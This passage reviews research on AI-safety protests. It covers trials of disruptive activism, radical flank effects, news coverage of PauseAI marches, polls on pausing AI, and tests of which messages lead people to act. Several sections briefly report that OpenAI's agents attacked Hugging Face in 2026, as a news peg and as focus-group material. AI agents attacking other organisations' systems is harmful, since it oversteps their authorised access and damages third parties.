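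The broadest test covers two years of protest instead of one campaign. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from a randomised trial with British adults. The researchers collected every mainstream news article about a disruptive environmental protest in the two years to October 2025 and drew 100 at random, favouring those with more readers. They gave each article to about 26 people and compared the 2,573 readers with 649 people who had read none of the articles.

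| Outcome | Without an article | Reported effect of reading one |
|---|---|---|
| Names the environment as a top national problem | 13% | Up 13% |
| Supports three environmental policies on average | 47% | Up 3% |
| Sees themselves as an environmentalist | 54% | Down 5% |
| Concern about climate change | Not reported | No measurable effect |
| Intention to act | Not reported | No measurable effect |

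It isn't clear whether these changes are percentage points or relative changes. For the first outcome, 13% would rise to 26% if they are percentage points, but to just under 15% if they are relative. Percentage points seem more likely, because a trial of this size would be unlikely to detect an increase of less than two points.

Whether this counts as success depends on which outcome matters most, and the researchers lean towards policy support. When they asked twelve colleagues, six agreed, one thought the loss of environmentalist identity mattered more, and five thought it was too uncertain to judge. Some readers who identified less as environmentalists may also have meant only that they were not like the activists in the article.

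### When one group makes another look moderate

Researchers call the part of a movement with the most extreme tactics or demands its radical flank. A radical flank can make the moderates look reasonable by comparison or make the whole movement look unreasonable.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested whether a radical group changes support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 people in total. Participants read about a moderate group and another from the same movement, and the researchers varied how radical the other group was. People supported the moderate group more when the other one used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderate group was described the same way each time, but it seemed less radical by contrast. Radical demands without radical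 tactics did not have this effect.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) then looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. YouGov surveyed about 1,400 people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for a week in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to about 53%. The researchers could not randomly assign who heard about the protests, so something else might explain part of the link between awareness and support.

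Two researchers worked on both the radical flank experiments and the experiments on extreme protest, and the results are compatible. A group that blocks a road can make itself less popular and a calmer group more popular at the same time. The net effect on the cause depends on which group people associate with it.

### Why the results differ

Feinberg and his colleagues compared extreme protest with moderate protest, whereas the trial of news articles compared disruptive protest with no news of a protest. Reading about a blockade could therefore be better for the cause than reading no protest news, but worse than reading about a peaceful march.

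A peaceful march may get no coverage. Suppose 50,000 people read about a march and it wins over 2% of them, a gain of 1,000 supporters. If 2 million people read about a blockade and it wins over 0.5%, the gain is 10,000. But if it puts off 0.5% instead, the movement loses 10,000. Because more people hear about disruptive protests, a small error in estimating their average effect makes a large difference to the number of supporters gained or lost.

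A protest can also attract new supporters while reducing public agreement with its aims. In April 2023, the animal rights group Animal Rising disrupted the Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race. More than 400 articles mentioned the protest in one day, and the group's sign-ups and donations rose sharply. Rogers, Özden and colleagues surveyed the public before and after, and found that the more people had heard about the protest, the more they had thought about animal welfare. But they also became less likely to agree that society needed to change how it treats animals used for entertainment.

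These losses came from people who already had little sympathy with the cause. People with very favourable views of animals became even more favourable, but they were a much smaller group. Feinberg and his colleagues found that prior opinion made less difference, so the pattern may not hold everywhere.

Most experiments record only people's first reactions, which may also change over time. Vandeweerdt notes that the small effects of single articles might build up over years or quickly disappear. The last Just Stop Oil survey was on 19 April, less than three weeks after the protests began, and a reader objected that a backlash might come later. The researchers thought some sign of a backlash would have appeared while the protests were in the news, but agreed that their surveys could not have detected a delayed one.

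### What applies to AI protests

None of these experiments concerned AI. The finding most likely to apply to AI protests is that people can dislike protesters without turning against their demands, since it appears in surveys of real campaigns as well as in experiments. Disruptive protests will also probably raise attention to AI risk more than support for a pause.

Just Stop Oil's depot blockades are perhaps the closest match to Stop AI's actions, because both groups obstructed the industry they opposed more than they obstructed the public. But 63% of British people had heard of Just Stop Oil's protests by the third survey, and most already took climate change seriously. A few protesters outside an office reach far fewer people, many of whom will be hearing about extinction from AI for the first time. Their opinions may be weaker and easier to move in either direction.

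PauseAI can't count on the radical flank effect. People who heard about Just Stop Oil already knew Friends of the Earth, which had been campaigning for half a century, and the experimenters told their participants about both groups. Few people could explain how PauseAI differs from Stop AI, let alone from Stop the AI Race. If they think all three are the same organisation, a blockade by one will count against the others. Stop AI's call for a permanent ban also may not make a temporary pause look moderate, because tactics, not demands, produced the contrast in the experiments.

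Hunger strikes are the least tested of these tactics. The studies of extreme protest mostly concern harm or disruption to other people, which a hunger strike avoids. Nobody knows whether reading about Reichstadter's 30 days without food makes people take AI risk more seriously or only makes them think worse of his judgement.

Researchers could answer much of this cheaply by adapting the British trial. They could show each participant a real news report about a Stop AI blockade, a hunger strike or a PauseAI march, or no report, and then ask about support for a pause, opinions of each group and willingness to act. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

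## How news media cover AI protests

Journalists decide whether to report a protest and how to describe it. Researchers call these decisions selection and description. Even when a protest is reported, readers can learn more about its effect on traffic than about the group's demand.

### Which protests get reported

Sociologists study which protests the media cover by comparing news reports with police records, which also list protests that went unreported. John McCarthy, Clark McPhail and Jackie Smith did this for demonstrations in Washington in 1982 and 1991, and found that national newspapers and television ignored most of them. Large demonstrations were the most likely to be covered, and those on subjects already in the news also had a better chance. Pamela Oliver and Daniel Myers made a similar comparison for public events in Madison, Wisconsin, in 1994. Local papers covered about a third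 of them, and favoured events that were large, were held in central locations or involved conflict.

Most AI protests have been too small to attract coverage by their size, so they have relied more on novelty and on a news peg, a current event that gives an editor a reason to run the story now. *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024), published in TIME a week before the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, reported protests in thirteen countries, though only about 20 people came to the one in London. In the week of the Paris summit in February 2025, the local paper Westminster Extra covered PauseAI UK's call for a treaty in *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*. It also recalled the group's first protest, at which two men handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies.

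The London march of February 2026 was small for a London protest, but PauseAI could call it the largest AI safety protest ever. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal covered it.

Campaigners can plan for a summit, but the events that prompted coverage in summer 2026 came without warning. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and Anthropic researchers warned of extinction in September, Foot wrote that PauseAI UK's message had "finally got mainstream media attention". Joseph Miller told him that the message had suddenly clicked.

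The warnings also shaped reports of the group's protest outside Downing Street that month. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) based its headline on an estimate by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Foot wrote of a 10% chance by the end of the decade, which shortens the period from ten years to about four. The two reports also give different dates for the protest.

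In November, Yeni Şafak was still using the Hugging Face attack, then four months old, to explain why people were marching. The drawback for the protesters is that the attack was a cybersecurity failure, so readers may take the march as a call for better computer security.

After the next serious AI incident, PauseAI UK hopes to have volunteers contact every major British newspaper and ask journalists to mention a global pause agreement in their coverage. This could get the demand into the news without a protest.

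Nobody seems to have compared a full list of AI protests with the news coverage, so it is unclear how many went unreported. Any comparison of published reports leaves those protests out.

### The protest paradigm

The protest paradigm is journalists' tendency to report protesters' appearance and disorder instead of their argument. Joseph Chan and Chin-Chuan Lee introduced the idea in a 1984 study of Hong Kong newspapers. A typical report of this kind describes odd costumes and scuffles, quotes the police more than the protesters, and leaves readers unsure why people were protesting.

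How common this is depends partly on which protests researchers study. Gruber (2022) pointed out that earlier studies had mostly covered single movements over short periods, and instead coded the main frames in 27,496 reports from eight British national newspapers over 26 years. Jiménez-Martínez, Orchard and Herrada (2025) analysed 361 television reports and argue that the paradigm's usual categories miss important parts of the coverage. They want researchers to stop sorting reports into those that legitimise a protest and those that don't.

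Summer Harlow, a journalism researcher who led an international study of protest coverage, said in *Study examines media coverage of protests worldwide* (2020) that the public is less likely to support a movement when coverage undermines its legitimacy. *Testing the Attenuation of Protest Paradigm News Coverage Effects* (Gil-López, Ahmed and Taylor, 2025) reports two later experiments with mixed results. Some participants read that protesters were violent, unlawful and disruptive, while others read a more balanced report. The researchers also varied the protesters' cause and the article's source. In the first experiment, the negative report had harmful effects regardless of what participants had thought of the cause beforehand. In the second, it made little difference once the researchers took participants' ideology into account.

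Hostile coverage can hurt a movement, but it does not always do so. In Kenward and Brick's experiment, a BBC report and a Daily Mail article had opposite effects, which suggests that the tone of coverage matters.

### Seven accounts of two marches

The table compares a small number of accounts of the London marches of February and November 2026, which are not a representative sample. PauseAI and an Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote about a march they had taken part in. *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (Evans, 2026) is an opinion column in The Spectator, a conservative British magazine. Evans doesn't name the march, but the route, the speakers and the meal in a church hall match the one in February.

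| Account and headline | Size | Who speaks | What the marchers want | Reply from companies or outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: PauseAI, "PauseAI holds largest ever AI safety protest in London" | More than 300 | Miller, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a Pull the Plug spokesperson | Company heads should publicly support a pause | No reply; Russell supports the warning |
| February: Transformer, "Scream if you want to move slower!" | About 300 at the peak, 500 over the day | Organisers, speakers and several marchers | A pause and binding citizens' assemblies | None |
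| February: Extinction Rebellion, "March Against the Machines" | Thousands | The writer and a passing lawyer | A pause while the public decides what to build | None |
| February: Evans, "My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march" | 100 at the opening rally | Unnamed speakers | "Binding new regulations" | None, but Evans argues back |
| November: Anews, "London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns" | Hundreds | Nobody, though it quotes placards | Tighter regulation | None |
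| November: Yeni Şafak, "London protesters demand pause on advanced AI" | Hundreds | Three marchers, by first name | A pause and tighter regulation | No reply; it cites a UN scientific panel's warning |
| November: Подмосковье сегодня, "Put AI on pause" (in Russian) | About 1,000 | One marcher, by first name | A pause and legal controls | None |

None of these accounts gives PauseAI's February demand in full. On its sign-up page, PauseAI made the pause conditional on everyone else stopping at the same time and on independent auditors checking. PauseAI itself was the first to simplify the demand, by leaving these conditions out of its press release. News outlets simplified it further or reported a different part of the campaign. MLex concentrated on what the coalition wanted from the British government, and Real Media described the march as a call for regulation.

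In November, Anews and Yeni Şafak were still repeating the press release's sentence about the February route and demand almost word for word, again without the conditions. Anews also described the new march with a phrase from the release, "focused specifically on AI as concerns over the new technology grow". A busy news desk may well reuse a campaign group's text, so a small group can influence coverage for months with little effort, and the text's omissions and exaggerations get repeated too.

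The marchers themselves called for the "regulation" mentioned in several reports, so the word is not a sign that journalists watered down a demand for a pause. Evans quotes a chant of "It's not too late to regulate", which the host made the crowd repeat. In November, Anews reported chants for more regulation and put regulation in its headline. The Russian report took its headline from a "Pause AI" placard. Reporters seem to have taken the demand from whatever they heard or saw, though two headlines are not much evidence.

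Evans comes closest to the protest paradigm. He describes the host's leather skirt, a pale student, a bus crawling behind the marchers and an ambulance stuck in the traffic, and jokes that most of the activists "can't wait to die". He never mentions a pause or names either of the main groups. But he is a columnist and free to mock, so his article is weak evidence of how reporters cover these marches. The article also includes a chant that if companies build "Big AI, every one of us will die", so a short slogan got the main fear across even in hostile coverage.

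The news reports are polite by comparison. Their main weakness is how little they explain. A reader of Anews learns that protesters think AI could cause extinction, but not how it might happen or why anyone believes it. Transformer, which is written for readers who already follow AI, explains much more about the groups and their disagreements.

None of these accounts includes a company's reply to the protesters or anyone with relevant expertise who disputes their claims. Evans rebuts them himself, arguing that technology creates more work than it destroys. He recalls that in the 1970s experts expected the silicon chip to leave almost everyone in Britain idle by 1999. He addresses fears about jobs, but not the fear that people could lose control of AI.

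Coverage that includes no reply to the protesters spares them some criticism, but leaves readers with no way to judge their claims. In PauseAI's press release, Russell says that most experts put the chance of human extinction between 10% and 50% if companies build superintelligence. IBTimes UK, reporting on the September protest, said that experts were split on both likelihood and timing. Foot included sceptics who suspected that the warnings were a marketing ploy, along with Miller's response to them.

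### "I know it sounds very science fiction"

Chris, one of the November marchers, twice told Yeni Şafak that his fear sounded like science fiction, but added that many experts shared it. This admission may have made him seem more sensible to skeptical readers, though it also gave anyone who wanted to dismiss him a phrase to quote.

Translations of the story treated this remark differently. Albeu's Albanian version, *Protestë në Londër për frenimin e IA-së së avancuar*, kept both mentions of science fiction. The Egyptian news site El Balad dropped them and paraphrased Chris's warning. Its headline began "Humanity will go extinct", although Chris had said only that AI could end human life. El Balad's readers therefore saw a more extreme prediction, without any sign that he was unsure how it would come across.

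Other protesters also raise the objections they expect. A marcher with a degree in computational intelligence told Transformer, "I'm not a luddite, but I wouldn't like to promote the extinction of humanity." Miller told Foot that people might understandably suspect "some bizarre marketing stunt". Nobody has tested whether such concessions help AI protesters. An experiment could give people Chris's interview with or without the two references to science fiction, then ask how credible he seemed and whether they supported a pause.

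### What systematic studies cover

Researchers have analysed news about AI on a large scale, but none of the main studies examines coverage of AI protests. The largest recent study is *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), in which Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans used software to sort millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 into topics. They also read the most typical texts in each topic and interviewed 57 AI professionals. They found three main debates: how developers should build AI, whether to see it as a tool or something closer to a mind, and how people should use it. The last includes whether to slow AI down or speed it up.

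Anthis and colleagues also describe earlier research on AI news. Fast and Horvitz studied 30 years of AI coverage in The New York Times and found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hopes for benefits such as better healthcare. Gilardi and colleagues measured the amount and tone of AI news and proposed four narratives, including existential risk and immediate harms to society.

These studies show that AI risk was in the news before the protests drew large crowds. They can't show whether journalists treated the protesters fairly, and the data from Anthis and colleagues end before the larger marches. A researcher could now collect every article on the London and San Francisco marches of 2026 and code them for signs of the protest paradigm. *Measuring the Protest Paradigm* compares two automated ways to do this, using nine categories and news agency reports from Latin America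 and Southern Europe. Researchers still measure the paradigm in different ways, so it would be sensible to check a sample of the results by hand.

### Attention and control

Lafayette College's *Protest Paradigm* describes a double bind, similar to the activist's dilemma, in which protesters need to stay calm for people to take their demands seriously, but an orderly march may get only two paragraphs from a news agency.

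PauseAI UK believes its marches interest the media more because many of its members have never protested before. Masullo, Brown and Harlow, whose research Lafayette College cites, found that news reports affect how people see a movement when they humanise the protesters and give them a voice. An interview with a worried newcomer could therefore help the movement more than another quotation from an organiser.

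But newcomers are less likely to repeat the official demand. In November, Chris wanted an immediate moratorium on training larger systems, while the man in the Russian report wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligence. A group can ask marchers to refer reporters to a spokesperson, but it would then lose some of the variety that attracted the reporters.

PauseAI UK is also protected by its name, which contains its demand. Any article that names the group tells readers roughly what it wants, even if the reporter gets everything else wrong. This didn't help with Evans, who left the name out. The name also can't include the conditions for a pause.

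Joint marches make coverage harder to control because reporters have more speakers and subjects to choose from. Marchers also decide for themselves what to emphasise. In February, a passer-by asked the Extinction Rebellion volunteer about her biggest fears. She thought first of warfare and surveillance, but she first mentioned the energy and water that data centres use because this was easier to explain to a stranger. A reporter who heard the same answer might well have written about water.

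## Public agreement with the demands and the messages that lead people to act

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly but don't want it to stop, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on a September 2026 poll. A pause falls between slowing and stopping, since it would halt the training of more capable models but leave existing ones in use. Someone who wants AI to slow down might therefore support or oppose a pause, depending on how a pollster describes it.

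### What pollsters have asked

The AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast", as did 70% of people under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 and over.

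Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. This is encouraging for supporters of a pause, because President Trump's main argument against slowing down is that China would gain an advantage. But respondents rated each goal separately, whereas a politician voting on a pause may have to choose between them.

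Earlier that month, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a different poll in which only half of voters said AI was moving too fast. The 14-point gap doesn't show that opinion changed between the polls, because one pollster surveyed voters and the other all adults, and small differences in wording can also shift a result.

Other pollsters have asked questions closer to the protesters' demands. YouGov and the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans about a pause soon after the 2023 open letter. In 2025, Gallup asked about safety rules, and the Future of Life Institute, which had published the letter, asked about superhuman AI.

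| Who asked | Who answered | Question in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | US adults, September 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast |
| Poll reported by Gold | Voters, September 2026 | Is AI moving too fast? | Half said yes |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, autumn 2025 | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
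| Gallup | US adults, 2025 | Should there be rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes |
| Rethink Priorities | About 2,400 US adults, 2023 | Do you support a pause on AI research? | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| YouGov | US adults, 2023 | The same, in several wordings | 58–61% support, 19–23% oppose |

The two 64% results measure largely different opinions. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want nothing more than stricter testing. The Future of Life Institute's figure is closer to measuring support for a demand, but it combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it is proven safe, as PauseAI would, with people who never want it, like Stop AI. The institute also campaigns for a ban, which gave it a reason to prefer wording that produces a high figure.

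Support for the pause ranged from 51% to 61%. Rethink Priorities suggested that its lower figure came partly from more neutral wording. Most people had only just heard of the idea in 2023, so many probably formed their opinions as they read the question.

A large majority in Gallup's poll wanted rules for AI even if that meant slower development. But slower development isn't much of a drawback to people who already think AI is moving too fast. A tougher question would mention lost investment or the possibility that China continues developing AI.

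General questions about regulation tend to get large majorities, but agreeing commits people to very little. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of Americans said technology companies had not done enough to prevent harm to society, and a majority across both parties wanted stricter regulation. In late October and early November, Hart Research surveyed 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six states. According to Segye Ilbo's *美 민주당 지지층, 차기 대선 후보에 "AI 기업 선거자금 거부해야"*, 88% wanted the party's next presidential candidate to promise a comprehensive AI law in the first year in office. Democratic strategists heard this result at an event hosted by Who Decides, a group that supports AI regulation. A comprehensive law could include a pause, or it could only require labels on AI images and set rules for chatbots.

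All these results concern AI and its regulation, so they measure support for the cause rather than for the protesters. Someone could share all these worries and still dislike the people who block OpenAI's doors.

### Opinion since the summer of 2026

The AP-NORC poll took place two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and in the same month as Jacob Coxon's warning, but a large majority wanted to slow AI down before these events. When YouGov surveyed about 1,000 American voters for the AI Policy Institute in July 2023, 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. The institute favours regulation and its question was different, so the two polls don't show that concern has fallen since then.

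Many people also hadn't heard of the attack. Most participants in focus groups that the opinion research firm Engagious ran in August learned about it there, according to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Focus groups are too small to show how many Americans knew about the attack, but it couldn't have changed the opinions of those who didn't.

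Polls can miss changes that matter a great deal to a small movement. A poll of 1,000 people would be unlikely to include any of the volunteers who signed up with PauseAI after Coxon's warning.

The longer trend is also unclear. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that about 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI, and that this share had held steady, but some campaigners say it fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Such a large disagreement probably comes from comparing different questions.

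People can also be concerned about AI without ranking it high among their problems. Trippenbach and Scala of the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The issue has probably become more important to people since then, at least locally. In the November 2026 American midterm elections, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that limited data centres, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*.

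### From agreeing to acting

In October 1983, about half a million people demonstrated in The Hague against plans to station American nuclear missiles in the Netherlands. The social psychologists Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema interviewed residents of a community near Amsterdam to find out who went. About three-quarters of the residents sympathised with the cause, and campaigners had reached about three-quarters of these sympathisers. A sixth of those reached wanted to go, and a third of that group went, which works out to about 3% of the residents.

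By this calculation, a message that raised sympathy from 75% to 80% would increase the share of residents who marched from about 3.1% to 3.3%. A message that doubled the share of people who wanted to go once campaigners had reached them would double the number of marchers. A cause that most people already support therefore gains more from motivating its sympathisers than from winning new ones. It isn't clear that a pause has as much support as the Dutch peace movement had, but support for slowing AI down comes close.

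Rethink Priorities found a similar gap between belief and worry in 2023. It estimated that 22% of American adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, but that 72% worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. *Effective AI Outreach*, an essay on how to talk to the public about AI risk, argues that at least 22% should then worry a lot, whereas fewer than 10% did. That expectation is too high, since most people don't think about death on an ordinary day even though everyone knows they will die.

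Some people act on their concerns privately, by using AI less. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that 42% of the 2,055 British adults in a June 2026 Deltapoll survey said they deliberately limited how much AI they used, mostly because of privacy and security. It adds that some of these people feel positive about AI. People can use a chatbot less without an organiser or any free time, but doing so puts no direct pressure on a government.

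Changing someone's mind can also take a different kind of message from getting them to act. In persuasion experiments, conversations with AI chatbots raised the share of people who signed a petition by almost 20 percentage points. But the chatbots' effects on attitudes did not predict their effects on behaviour. Information changed attitudes, but the researchers found no evidence that it drove action. A leaflet explaining how people might lose control of AI could therefore convince readers without bringing any of them to a march.

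To find out what moves people to act, researchers need to record actions. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this in a study of AI and jobs, in which 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy answered questions and could sign petitions on Change.org. The participants knew little about AI, were mostly pessimistic about its effect on work and wanted governments to do more. Even so, AI had not become a strongly polarising political issue in these countries.

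### Social Change Lab's trial

In a funding proposal on Manifund, Social Change Lab called the difference between concern and participation a "mobilization gap". It planned to show people arguments about different AI harms and record whether they signed a petition or joined a campaign group. Its March 2026 trial, which was randomised and preregistered, tested 11 arguments on 3,467 British adults.

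An index combining the results measured how willing each argument made people to act. Harm to the environment scored highest, at 100. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships scored 38, and human extinction scored lowest, at 14. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the scores are relative to the best argument. On such a scale a small difference can look huge, so the scores don't show that the environmental argument worked seven times as well as the one about extinction. Suppose that signatures are the only outcome, zero is the result for people who read no argument, and 100 is the result for the most effective argument. Both sets of invented results below would then give extinction a score of 14.

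| Invented results | Sign after no argument | Sign after the environmental argument | Sign after the extinction argument | Extinction's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small differences | 25% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 14 |
| Large differences | 10% | 45% | 15% | 14 |

A campaigner who switched from an extinction message to an environmental one would gain 3 signatures for every 100 readers in the first row and 30 in the second. A real index can combine several outcomes and define zero differently, but it has the same problem. Campaigners need the raw percentages to decide whether switching is worthwhile.

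The small differences in the first row could also be due to chance. If each participant read one argument, about 315 people read each of them, and two equally good arguments could easily differ by five or six percentage points in signatures. One reason to build an index from many answers is that it is less noisy than a single petition.

The participants were more willing to act on harms that were already happening and on harms to other people, especially those they felt responsible for. Anger was the emotion most closely tied to action. Data centres that use up a town's water fit this pattern, since the harm is current and there is a company to be angry with. But people who already cared about AI may have been both angrier and more willing to sign, in which case making others angry would achieve less than the result suggests. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* describes a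 study in which petitions expressing outrage spread further but did not get more signatures.

The news can also affect such a ranking. During the trial, the chatbot Grok caused a scandal by producing sexualised images of real people, and participants' comments about child safety became angrier in the week the scandal peaked. A trial in another month might have put the harms in a different order.

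In research by Social Change Lab that Transformer saw, autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat, but not the issue people were most willing to act on. A campaigner who chose the message that scared people most would have picked weapons over water.

### An American test of 18 messages

Trippenbach and colleagues ran the closest American equivalent in October 2025, testing 18 short messages on 1,063 people. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition.

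Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall and was worst or second worst for most groups. It did slightly better among 18- to 24-year-olds, ranking fourth of the six themes. Mental health had a low average mainly because of one unpopular message about an AI therapist.

This method is good at ranking messages because people can't give them all the same high mark. But one message has to come first even if a reader finds all four dull. The participants also only predicted what would move them. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. This might help explain why jobs came top in the American test but only reached 58 in the British trial, although the countries, arguments and methods also differed. The American test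 did not include a message about the environment.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why messages about extinction did poorly. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they struggle to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. The evidence for the first reason is mixed. It comes from experiments in which reminders of death made people defend their existing beliefs, but an attempt by many laboratories to replicate a central experiment failed.

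The movement against nuclear weapons is an obvious counterexample, since it drew enormous crowds with a message about mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If they are right, AI protesters have to make an unfamiliar danger easier to picture. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* offers some hope that they can. In the study it describes, the most compelling story was about one identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. That story was about a hypothetical future, while the others came from real news reports. So a story can be compelling even if the harm hasn't happened yet, though the harm in this one was much smaller than extinction.

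### What extinction messages do to opinion

Extinction messages can change what people think even if they are poor at getting signatures. In experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, people who read about AI as a threat to human existence became more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about harms already happening.

This result weakens the old complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms, but it doesn't weaken the complaint that such talk draws grants and official attention away from those harms.

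A longer encounter may change people's views more. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent rose from about 50% to about 70%.

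The median exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, so it could only move in large steps. On average the estimates rose by about 6 percentage points, and 61% of the participants did not change their answer. Nine of the 15 participants who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

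The audience had chosen to spend an evening at a talk about a book on AI risk. Even before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Kestin and Soares asked them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unhindered, which probably also raised their estimates of the risk. The comparison leaves out about half of the roughly 180 people in the room, no similar group heard a different talk, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. The researchers also didn't ask whether anyone intended to act. The result mainly suggests that newcomers who will listen for an hour can change their minds, which is a good reason for PauseAI to hold talks as well as marches.

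The Engagious focus groups suggest that describing a real incident can help persuade people that an AI catastrophe is plausible. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script, so researchers could see which sentences they liked. Engagious tested conservative and liberal men and women in late July, rewrote the script, and ran a second round in August. The first script argued for worrying about catastrophe by citing warnings from AI executives, and these warnings convinced liberals more than conservatives. The second script described the Hugging Face attack instead. Participants who might have dismissed the danger as scaremongering found it plausible, and many were horrified.

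The new script also included an acknowledgement that the subject sounded like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have contributed, and the researchers had no control group. But the result fits the idea that people need an example before they can take an unfamiliar danger seriously.

### A signature for regulation is not a vote for a pause

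Participants in the British trial signed a petition for AI regulation, but PauseAI wants a halt to frontier AI development. An argument can be very good at winning support for regulation and useless for winning support for a halt, so the trial doesn't show that PauseAI should talk about water.

People who dislike data centres' use of water have good reason to support a law on water, but much less reason to support a treaty with China that stops the training of larger models everywhere. A pause would be costly and disruptive, so its supporters need to believe that the danger is very large. Suppose that 40% of people sign a petition for regulation after reading about the environment and 30% after reading about extinction, while for a petition for a pause the figures are 15% and 20%. The environmental argument would then be more effective for regulation, and the extinction argument for a pause.

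These numbers are invented, and the real results could favour either argument. To tell 15% from 20% reliably, researchers would need about 900 readers for each argument, nearly three times as many as in the British trial.

The Engagious groups give some support to this worry. Whether or not they feared a future catastrophe, participants backed six measures, including government testing of AI systems, a duty to report incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. A campaign group that wants these rules may hardly need to mention extinction. But none of the six would halt the training of larger models, so the finding doesn't help PauseAI with its main demand.

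The same groups were more receptive to a treaty. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China free to carry on, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. PauseAI already says that a pause has to be global, and it might do well to start with that point when addressing this audience. Conservatives also preferred specific measures to "more regulation", which they associated with bureaucracy. This is weak evidence against chanting for regulation, as protesters did at the London marches.

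### Whether to lead with extinction

One argument for leading with extinction is that it best justifies the demand for a worldwide pause. People who join for another reason may leave once a different remedy addresses their concern. Campaigners who fear extinction but talk mainly about electricity bills also risk looking dishonest to anyone who reads their website.

A protest group doesn't need to move the average person. Suppose an argument about the environment gets 30 of every 100 readers to sign a petition but none to volunteer, while an argument about extinction gets 20 to sign and one to volunteer every weekend. If 315 people read the extinction argument, about three would volunteer, which is too few to detect in a trial but very valuable to a chapter with 20 regular helpers. PauseAI's record week for sign-ups came after an insider warned that AI could kill everyone, although the group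 can't tell yet how many of the people who signed up will stay.

The tests may also be out of date, because both the British and American trials took place before the Hugging Face attack. Messages about extinction could be more effective now that campaigners can point to a real incident.

Extinction, however, came last in two countries and by two different methods, and together those results are harder to dismiss than either one alone. Talk of extinction can also make people feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to reporters about the AP-NORC poll, brought up the film *Terminator*, in which machines turn on people, and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners to move away from stories of inevitable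 harm and to explain how people can design AI differently. The advice is for people who want fairer AI, but a group that predicts extinction also has to convince its audience that a march could help prevent it.

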